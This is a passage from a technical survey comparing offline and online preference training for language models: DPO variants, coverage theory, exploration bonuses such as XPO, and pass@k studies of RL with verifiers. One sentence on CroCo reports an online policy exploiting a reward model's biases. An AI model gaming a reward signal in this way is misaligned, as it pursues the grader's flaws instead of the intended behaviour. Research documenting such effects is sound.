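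This challenges the proposed reason for the reward model's advantage, but not the advantage itself. The Hamiltonian result also agrees with a finding by Tang and colleagues, whose offline policies became better than their online policies at picking the winner in the original pairs, yet produced worse responses. Among the offline runs, a policy's accuracy at this task had little relation to the quality of its responses.

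### Passing the grader's knowledge to an offline policy

If an accurate grader is part of the online advantage, an offline method might use one without generating any new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. It first fits a separate preference model to the offline data. If $\hat p$ is that model's probability that the recorded winner is better, DP3O trains the policy to predict

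$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha = 1$, where the target is always 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a close pair with $\hat p = 0.6$ has a target of 0.8. The policy thus learns how clear each preference was as well as which response won.

In their controlled experiment, the policy and the preference model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a larger reward model supplied the true preferences. Iterative DPO used the fitted preference model to grade the policy's new responses over three rounds. The win rates in the table are averages over comparisons with the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses.

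| Method | New responses? | Average win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | Training time without flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 63.3% | 49.1% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | No | 68.0% | 59.6% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 2.7 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as performing comparably to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closed only about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. That half must come from the grader, since DP3O used the same responses as DPO. The rest may come from iterative DPO's new responses, or from grader knowledge that the soft labels did not capture.

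The methods ranked differently when the labels were noisy. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while DP3O scored 39.9% and DPO 37.6%. Training on fresh responses can therefore hurt performance when the grader is poor.

Another test supports the idea that separate preference models learn simpler functions. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implied preference model memorised the flipped labels, while the separate model fit them no better than chance. The separate model may therefore perform better partly because it is less able to fit noise.

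### How recent the responses must be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* comes closest to isolating the value of generating responses with an updated model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline runs used that model's own responses, and all runs on a given task used the same grader. The DPO runs differed mainly in how often they updated the copy of the model that generated responses.

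A program checked answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored responses to real users' open-ended prompts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). A dash means no result was reported.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
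|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved every score but lagged well behind the online methods. On mathematics, updating the generator only once every 100 steps closed nearly all of the gap. In open-ended training, an interval of 100 steps was unstable, and an interval of 10 recovered almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval but less than half of it on Arena-Hard. This broadly agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm.

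Offline DPO learned from the same grader, so a better grader cannot explain these results. Updated responses may help by keeping the training pairs close to what the model currently produces and by letting the grader judge responses that the starting model seldom gave. In mathematics, a problem is useful for DPO only if the model has produced both a right and a wrong answer to it. As the model improves, it may solve problems that it previously always failed, making them useful for training.

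The gains on open-ended requests also had a cost. Online DPO on those requests alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Where online methods fail or offline methods catch up

Training on fresh responses with an accurate grader does not always improve a model. Xu and colleagues trained 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models on programming problems, using test cases as the grader. On the introductory problems of the APPS benchmark, PPO raised the share solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 44.4%, but iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. On the harder CodeContests problems, each model could submit 10 of 1,000 generated programs. The fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, compared with 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After offline DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none and produced many meaningless snippets.

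Iterative DPO failed for Xu and colleagues, whereas online DPO succeeded in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The two set-ups differed in more than the task. On APPS, Xu and colleagues took only five samples per problem and used a solution from the dataset when the model had found none, so many of their preferred responses were programs the model would rarely have written itself.

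PPO also depended heavily on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and without the improvements Xu and colleagues recommend, it lowered the score on introductory APPS problems to 18.0%, less than half its starting level. A comparison with poorly tuned PPO could easily have favoured offline training.

Model size can also reverse the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 0.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO scored 32.45%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning, and had the largest gain of any method at that size. According to the paper, this happened because only the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from them.

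In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO beat online DPO with the same reward model. Offline training settled about 0.6 above the baseline, while online training stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this to the online policy exploiting the reward model's biases. The difference is small, and the comparison does not test that explanation separately. Still, it is consistent with iterative DPO's collapse under noisy labels.

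### Which causes remain

The experiments measure different gaps because some offline runs start with more of online training's advantages than others. An offline run trained on other models' responses lacks a separate grader, responses from the model being trained, and new responses as that model changes. An offline run trained on graded samples from the starting model lacks only the new responses.

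| Experiment | What both sides shared | What differed | Causes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, shuffled data | Responses, labels and loss | Order of the data | Mismatch between the data and the current policy |
| Swamy and colleagues, summaries | Human comparisons, loss and starting model | Source of the responses, use of a reward model | A better grader, responses from the model itself |
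| Zhang and colleagues, DPO and DP3O | Responses and starting model | Soft labels from a preference model | A better grader |
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, DPO runs | Prompts, grader and starting model | Age of the responses | Mismatch with the current policy, judgments of new responses |
| Xu and colleagues, programming | Test cases and starting model | Loss, source and age of the responses | All of these, and the choice of algorithm |

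A better grader cannot fully explain the gap, because in the shuffling test the offline learner had the online grader's labels for exactly the same responses and still performed worse. Outdated responses cannot fully explain it either, since DP3O improved on DPO without any new responses. Some gains also don't require constant updating, since each online round in Swamy and colleagues' experiments sampled from a fixed model.

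How much each of these causes contributes is still uncertain. Measuring this would require an experiment that varies grader quality and response age independently while keeping the model and task fixed.

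## Sampling from the current model versus deliberate exploration

Online DPO, PPO and GRPO explore passively, grading whatever responses the current model happens to sample. In deliberate exploration, the algorithm favours responses because they are novel or informative, for example through a bonus in the training objective. Passive exploration can work very well if the reference model sometimes gives good responses, but if it almost never does, training may run for a long time without one good response to learn from.

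### How on-policy sampling improves its own coverage

Kim and colleagues analysed online DPO without an exploration bonus. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator compares them, and DPO trains the next policy on the new pairs. The analysis assumes that a weighted sum of known features determines how the policy differs from the reference model. It also assumes that every label reflects the true preferences, so it doesn't apply when the labels come from a reward model fitted once to old comparisons.

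Let $\Delta_k$ bound the distance between the policy's weights and the best policy's weights after $k$ rounds, and let $W$ be its value at the start. Let $C(\Delta)$ be the worst feature-level coverage of the best policy by any policy within distance $\Delta$ of it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, and taking $\beta$ to be about $1/W$, a round with $n$ comparisons gives

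$$\Delta_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{W^2\, C(\Delta_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the best one covers it better, so its samples are more informative, and the next policy trained on them is closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

They show that $C(\Delta)$ never exceeds $\exp(2\Delta)$. If it equals that limit and starts at 1,000, $W$ is about 3.45. With 120,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives these values:

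| Round | Coverage constant of the sampling policy | Distance from the best policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.010 |

If all 360,000 comparisons came from the reference model instead, the same formula would give a distance of 0.18.

Kim and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference model. In the worst case, such a method needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\epsilon$ of the best weights. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $W^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C \ln(W/\epsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, on-policy DPO needs about 120,000 comparisons and the reference-only method needs 10 million, up to constants and logarithms. The paper's introduction gives the on-policy total as $C \ln(1/\epsilon)$, which would be only 4,600, but the full result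 includes the larger $W^2/\epsilon^2$ term. Because preference labels are noisy, high precision takes many comparisons however the responses are chosen, but on-policy sampling avoids multiplying that number by $C$.

The first round still needs roughly $C$ comparisons, because its responses come from the reference model. A much smaller batch will probably miss important kinds of responses that this model rarely gives, and the next policy will be no better at producing them. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

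Their experiments agree with the theory, though they do not isolate coverage as the cause. On Reddit summaries, five rounds of on-policy DPO clearly beat five passes of DPO over the first round's pairs. The offline version levelled off early and declined after its first pass. On general conversation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 started at 32.0%. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, while on-policy training raised it to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. In both tests, on-policy training used new labels every round, so part of its advantage may have come from having more labels.

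More rounds do not always help. The win rate of REBEL, the online method that fits differences in reward, peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. REBEL penalises departure from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model, so each round reweights the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again. After many rounds, only the highest-scoring response remains.

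### Choosing comparisons in advance

If poor coverage makes the first round inefficient, a developer could include responses that the reference model would rarely give. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that does this by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that the developer computes before training.

The fixed distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing experiments. It spreads the samples to minimize the largest uncertainty about any possible response. In the earlier example with features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, the design would give half of the samples to the first response and half to the third, because comparing these two extremes gives the most information about the weights. This split does not depend on how often the reference model produces either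 response.

With this sampler, DPO needs only two rounds, each with on the order of $d W^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features. This number does not depend on the coverage constant. Well-chosen data can therefore replace much of the interaction that on-policy training needs.

Using the sampler with a language model would be difficult because the developer must know the relevant features and solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their method can avoid going through all the prompts, and their reported experiments do not include the sampler.

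### When the best response is too rare to sample

Coverage improvement starts only after a batch of about $C$ comparisons, and $C$ can be enormous. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, showed how passive exploration then fails. Their Proposition 2.1 concerns a single prompt with two possible responses and a $\beta$ below about 0.087. For some reference model, every policy that online DPO produces in its first

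$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds can fall short of the best policy by at least 1/8 on the standard objective. The chance of this does not shrink as $\beta$ does. Each round consists of one comparison.

Suppose the reference model almost always gives response A and gives a better response, B, about 3.7 times in a million. If B's reward is higher by 0.5 and $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of B by $e^{50}$, so it gives B almost every time. But online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, and nearly every pair is two copies of A. Comparing A with itself gives the same loss for every policy, so these pairs don't change the policy. After 134,000 rounds, the limit in the proposition at $\beta = 0.01$, there is still a 37% chance that B has never appeared.

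On-policy sampling corrects some failures, but not this one. Even with accurately labeled responses from the current model, online DPO does no better than offline DPO here because the same response is missing from both datasets.

The limit depends on $\beta$. It is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ but only 6 at 0.05. Kim and colleagues describe values between 0.01 and 0.1 as standard in practice, so the limit can be a serious problem or irrelevant within the usual settings. The proposition also describes the worst case over reference models.

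In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, fits a model to the preferences and moves to the policy that looks best under that model, with no exploration bonus. They proved that its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In their simulations, it performed about as well as algorithms with explicit exploration.

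The proof relies on the KL penalty limiting the best policy's probability ratios to $\exp(1/\beta)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. But this factor also appears in the bound, where it grows from 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ to about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The two results are therefore compatible. Exploration is unnecessary when a strong penalty keeps the target near the reference model, but passive sampling may never find the distant targets that a weak penalty allows.

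### A bonus for leaving familiar responses

Xie and colleagues proposed exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y$.
2. An annotator compares the two, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. The algorithm fits the next policy to all the pairs collected so far by minimising

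$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{DPO loss} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The second sum is the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Minimising this sum lowers the probability of responses the reference model has already given, which leaves more probability for all others. In the example with A and B, the DPO loss is the same for all policies as long as only A has appeared, so the bonus alone determines the next policy. It lowers the probability of A until the policy samples B, which is then compared with an A from the reference model. If B wins, the DPO loss favours it from then on, and if B keeps losing, the DPO loss lowers its probability again.

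The bonus is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning theory. An optimistic agent acts as if untested options were as good as the evidence allows. It then either receives a high reward or learns that the option was worse than it had assumed. To see the connection, recall that for the best policy and every response $y$,

$$\beta \log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

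The left-hand side is the highest value the standard objective can reach on that prompt. For any other policy, the right-hand side estimates the value that policy implies. Lowering the probability of a reference response raises this estimate, so the bonus favors policies that imply more reward is available than the reference model's responses have received.

Drawing one response from the reference model also matters. Xie and colleagues say that sampling both responses from the current policy can keep the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. A policy that has settled on one response would again compare that response with itself.

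XPO's guarantee replaces the reference model's coverage with a quantity called coverability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi,\, x,\, y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This quantity, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the coverage constant under the best possible data distribution. In the earlier three-response example, the global coverage constant was 1,000 because the reference model so rarely produces C. Sampling each response a third of the time lowers it to 3. XPO comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after roughly $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ rounds, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, but none that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

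For language models, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies under consideration have a lot in common. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks. Exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small.

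### Fewer graded responses, but a limit on computation

Foster and colleagues asked whether exploration can reduce computation as well as the number of labels. They count the responses someone grades separately from the responses the algorithm samples. They model access to the language model as a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns a response with its features. A weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while a strong oracle can sample from any policy in the class under study, which again consists of the reference model reweighted by known features.

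The two costs behave differently. For this class, XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ graded responses, however poor the reference model's coverage. But Foster and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary for efficient computation, even with the strong oracle. Let $C_{\max}$ be the coverage coefficient of the best policy. With rewards in a range of 1 and enough features, an algorithm must draw on the order of

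$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right\}$$

samples in the worst case, unless it grades a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof hides one good response that the reference model rarely gives. An algorithm can search through the possible feature weights for a policy that favours it, which takes exponentially long when there are many features, or it can keep sampling until the response turns up.

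More generally, Foster and colleagues describe the limit as $C_{\max}$ or $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, whichever is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The KL penalty already keeps $C_{\max}$ within $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, so the second term does not lower the limit. The precise theorem is weaker at moderate penalties, guaranteeing that only about 150 samples are required at $\beta = 0.1$, but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$.

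The SpannerSampling algorithm still draws many samples but keeps the number of graded responses low. In its first phase, it draws pairs from the reference model and compares their features with those of the pairs it has already selected. It requests grades for a new pair only if the pair differs in a direction that the selected pairs cover poorly. Each selection leaves fewer such directions, so the number of graded pairs stays limited even if the algorithm draws millions.

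In its second phase, SpannerSampling estimates the reward from the graded pairs. To find responses with high estimates, it draws candidates from the reference model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. If the selected pairs give too little information about a response, the algorithm ignores its estimate. Ignoring these estimates keeps the search within what the reference model covers. Finding one accepted response takes roughly $C_{\max}$ draws. Annotators grade the accepted responses, and the algorithm updates its reward estimate.

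The number of graded responses grows as

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{d^2}{\min\{\epsilon, \beta\}}$$

and does not depend on coverage. The number of samples is proportional to $C_{\max}$ but also to the square of the number of graded responses. With 10 features, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $C_{\max} = 1{,}000$, the formulas give about 10,000 graded responses and $10^{13}$ samples, before constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the sample count can be lower. Their final policy also has a running cost, since each answer it gives takes about $C_{\max}$ draws from the reference model.

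Foster and colleagues proved that a better bonus cannot, in general, replace this filtering. If an algorithm samples every response it submits for grading directly from a policy in the class, as online DPO and XPO do, it cannot guarantee both a small number of graded responses and a polynomial running time, even if the running time may grow with $\exp(1/\beta)$. The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in the features so that almost every policy gives an uninformative response nearly all the time. The only exceptions are policies whose weights nearly solve the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because it filters the reference model's samples instead of searching for a policy that produces informative ones.

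The theorem assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard such puzzles are. It means that XPO's small sample bound comes with no general guarantee that the training can be computed quickly. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not predict that XPO will fail on ordinary prompts.

### Bonuses that leave the policy unchanged

Another common exploration bonus trains the reward model to fit the comparisons while also maximizing the best achievable value of the standard objective. This is meant to make the reward model give high scores to untested responses. But Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that under a KL penalty, this bonus leads to exactly the same set of policies as training without it.

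The proof is short. For a reward $r$, the best achievable value on a prompt is

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If we write the reward in terms of its policy, as DPO does, $\exp(r/\beta)$ becomes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of that ratio over the reference model's responses is 1 for every policy, so its logarithm is 0 and the bonus is constant. In terms of the original reward, adding the same amount to every response's score increases the bonus but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy.

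Li and colleagues direct this objection at the theory behind two algorithms, SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation). Both avoid the problem in practice. SELM measures rewards relative to responses from the reference model, so raising every score equally no longer helps, and its bonus takes the same form as XPO's. VPO fixes the average reward over a separate distribution of responses, but its implementation uses rejected responses in place of that distribution. XPO's bonus is derived differently, and the proof does not apply to it.

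These adjustments depend on the KL penalty. Li and colleagues showed that with several other divergences, the common bonus is harmful because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. When they replaced KL divergence with the Hellinger distance, the bonus lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate against the starting model from 71.1% to 68.2%.

Their repair, the general exploratory bonus, makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model's probabilities in a way that offsets this pull. A valid bonus must push harder towards a response the less often the reference model gives it. One simple version for the KL penalty is

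$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model's usual responses. The bonuses that SELM, VPO and XPO use in practice are also special cases. The repair needs no extra samples, and Li and colleagues apply it only to rejected responses so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

Their condition uses rarity under the reference model as a proxy for uncertainty. After several rounds, however, annotators may have graded many responses that the reference model rarely produces, so a rare response is not always an uncertain one. Most rare responses are also bad, and the bonus depends on the preference data to rule them out.

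### Tests on language models

Exploration bonuses have brought small gains on ordinary alignment tasks. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for iterative DPO. They warn that a different random seed can change such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain.

Li and colleagues compared the bonuses using the same set-up, with three rounds of training and a reward model as the annotator. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

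| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General exploratory bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The repaired bonus beat DPO on both models, but by less than 3 points. Each of the earlier methods fell below DPO on at least one model. The responses also became only slightly more varied, with a measure of distinct four-word sequences rising from 0.842 to at most 0.845.

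The gains were larger on problems that the starting model usually failed. Li and colleagues removed the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a verifier to mark answers right or wrong. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with DPO solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and the models trained with the repaired bonuses solved 64.6% to 65.8%. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved rose from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%, though this is a difference of about two problems out of 30. These results fit the theory, which predicts that exploration matters most when good responses are rare.

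Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty with the model's own internal states. They average the states over a response's tokens to get a vector $h$ and define its novelty, given earlier responses $h_1, \dots, h_{i-1}$, as

$$h^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j<i} h_j h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} h$$

This closely resembles the expression for feature-level coverage. It is large when a response points in a direction that earlier responses don't cover, so a different approach to the problem should score much higher than a rewording of an earlier answer.

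They first tested the measure without any training. The model generated a large pool of answers, and the algorithm passed the most varied ones to a verifier. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They measured efficiency by how many answers the verifier checked before finding a correct one. Like SpannerSampling, the method saved checks but not sampling, since the model still had to generate the whole pool.

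Tuyls and colleagues then added to the reward in GRPO a version of the bonus that scores each answer against the others in its group. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many AIME 2024 problems with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. It did slightly worse than a model trained with Unlikeliness, another exploration method, when given fewer than 64 attempts, but better when given more.

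A novelty bonus also gives GRPO a signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because it makes their otherwise equal rewards differ. But the signal favours answers that differ from the others, and these may be no closer to correct. The bonus also applies only to answers the current model has produced. If a solution is very unlikely under the reference model, training has to reach it through a series of intermediate answers, each likely enough to be sampled.

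## Whether reinforcement learning with verifiers goes beyond the base model

A verifier can grade solutions that no dataset contains, so reinforcement learning with verifiers can reward them. But the model must produce such a solution first, and at the start of training it samples from the reference model, which work on verifiers calls the base model. Researchers disagree about how far this training can take a model beyond the base model.

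### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets no reward signal from a question when every answer in the group is wrong. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 1.6% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a dead zone, because the questions at the edge of a model's ability are the least likely to produce a signal. Even a run that makes 20 passes over its questions, with 8 answers each time, would produce a correct answer to such a question only about 15% of the time if the success rate stayed the same.

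Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that the exact optimum of the standard objective never lowers the success rate on any question. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of 0.001 would become 96%, but a rate of one in a trillion would still be only about 2 in 100 million. Real training departs from this optimum because it can't reward correct answers it has not sampled, and because its updates for one question also change the answers to others.

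That side effect can be useful, because practice on questions the model sometimes solves may raise its success rate on one it has always failed, until a group contains a correct answer. Some algorithms also learn from groups with no correct answers, by giving each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely but, as with likelihood displacement, does not ensure that the freed probability moves to a correct answer.

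### Measuring reach with pass@k

The usual test of what a model can reach is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy at $k = 1$, while at large $k$ it shows which problems the model can solve within $k$ samples. Any correct answer counts, whatever its wording, so pass@k measures coverage of the behaviour rather than of one particular text.

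Training can improve pass@1 and worsen pass@k. Consider a test with only two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it from the seventh attempt onwards.

Even if every attempt at a problem fails, the success rate may still be above zero. After $n$ failures, its 95% upper confidence bound is about $3/n$, which is 1.2% for 256 failures and 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, for 8,192.

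Pass@k tests often use nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. A correct answer that needs a discarded token cannot appear in such a test.

### The base model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that this training doesn't extend the range of problems the base model can solve. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to versions trained by reinforcement learning, using six benchmarks that ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images, and used values of $k$ up to 1,024.

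The trained models scored higher than the base models at small $k$ on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In another run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

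On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned the trained model's answers about as high a probability as the likelier of its own answers, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce but did not teach it new reasoning.

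Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. A small KL penalty left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so staying closer to the base model did not preserve the base model's coverage. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the drop in pass@k.

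Distillation gave the opposite result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Those solutions came from a stronger model, so they covered reasoning the student would rarely have produced.

### Solutions kept, gained and lost

An overall pass@k score does not show which questions a model solves, so Wu and colleagues compared the base and trained models question by question. They counted a question as kept if both models solved it at least once, gained if only the trained model did, and lost if only the base model did. Most mathematics comparisons used 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, and the other tasks used between 1,024 and 16,384.

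| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, though the losses were small compared with the number it kept. The larger models had little room for gains on some benchmarks because their base models already solved nearly every question.

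Whether a task counts as "gained" depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. On a set of dice problems, the base model solved nothing in four attempts per problem, while ProRL, a model trained for an unusually long time, solved 82%. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved them all. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 88% of the problems on the first attempt and the base model none, yet the base model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts. On Boxnet, a planning task, ProRL still led at the largest budget of 16,384 attempts, solving 49.2% of the problems compared with the base model's 34.5%.

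A model that solves a problem in one attempt is very different in practice from one that needs thousands, particularly when nobody can check the answers. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem therefore omits most of what training achieved on the dice and graph tasks. But these results also show that many abilities that seemed new were already present at low probability.

### Were the base model's successes lucky guesses?

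A model can reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such successes inflate the base model's score at large $k$.

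Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before answering. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 10% of the attempts with bad reasoning do. In a large group, correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of about 1.5 and bad reasoning about −0.4. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, but correct reasoning is rewarded more often. The argument requires a group with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't explain how a model could learn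 to solve a question it always fails.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. CoT-Pass@K results show that the trained model reasons correctly more often. However, a base model that produces no correct reasoning in 1,024 attempts might still do so with more attempts, and the automated judge may make mistakes.

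### Longer training

Another reply is that the training runs in these comparisons were too short. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to test this. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. Liu's group reported new reasoning patterns after training, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

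ProRL trains on a range of tasks with GRPO and uses several methods to keep the model's answers varied. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, which lets the policy move further from the original model than a KL penalty with a fixed reference would allow.

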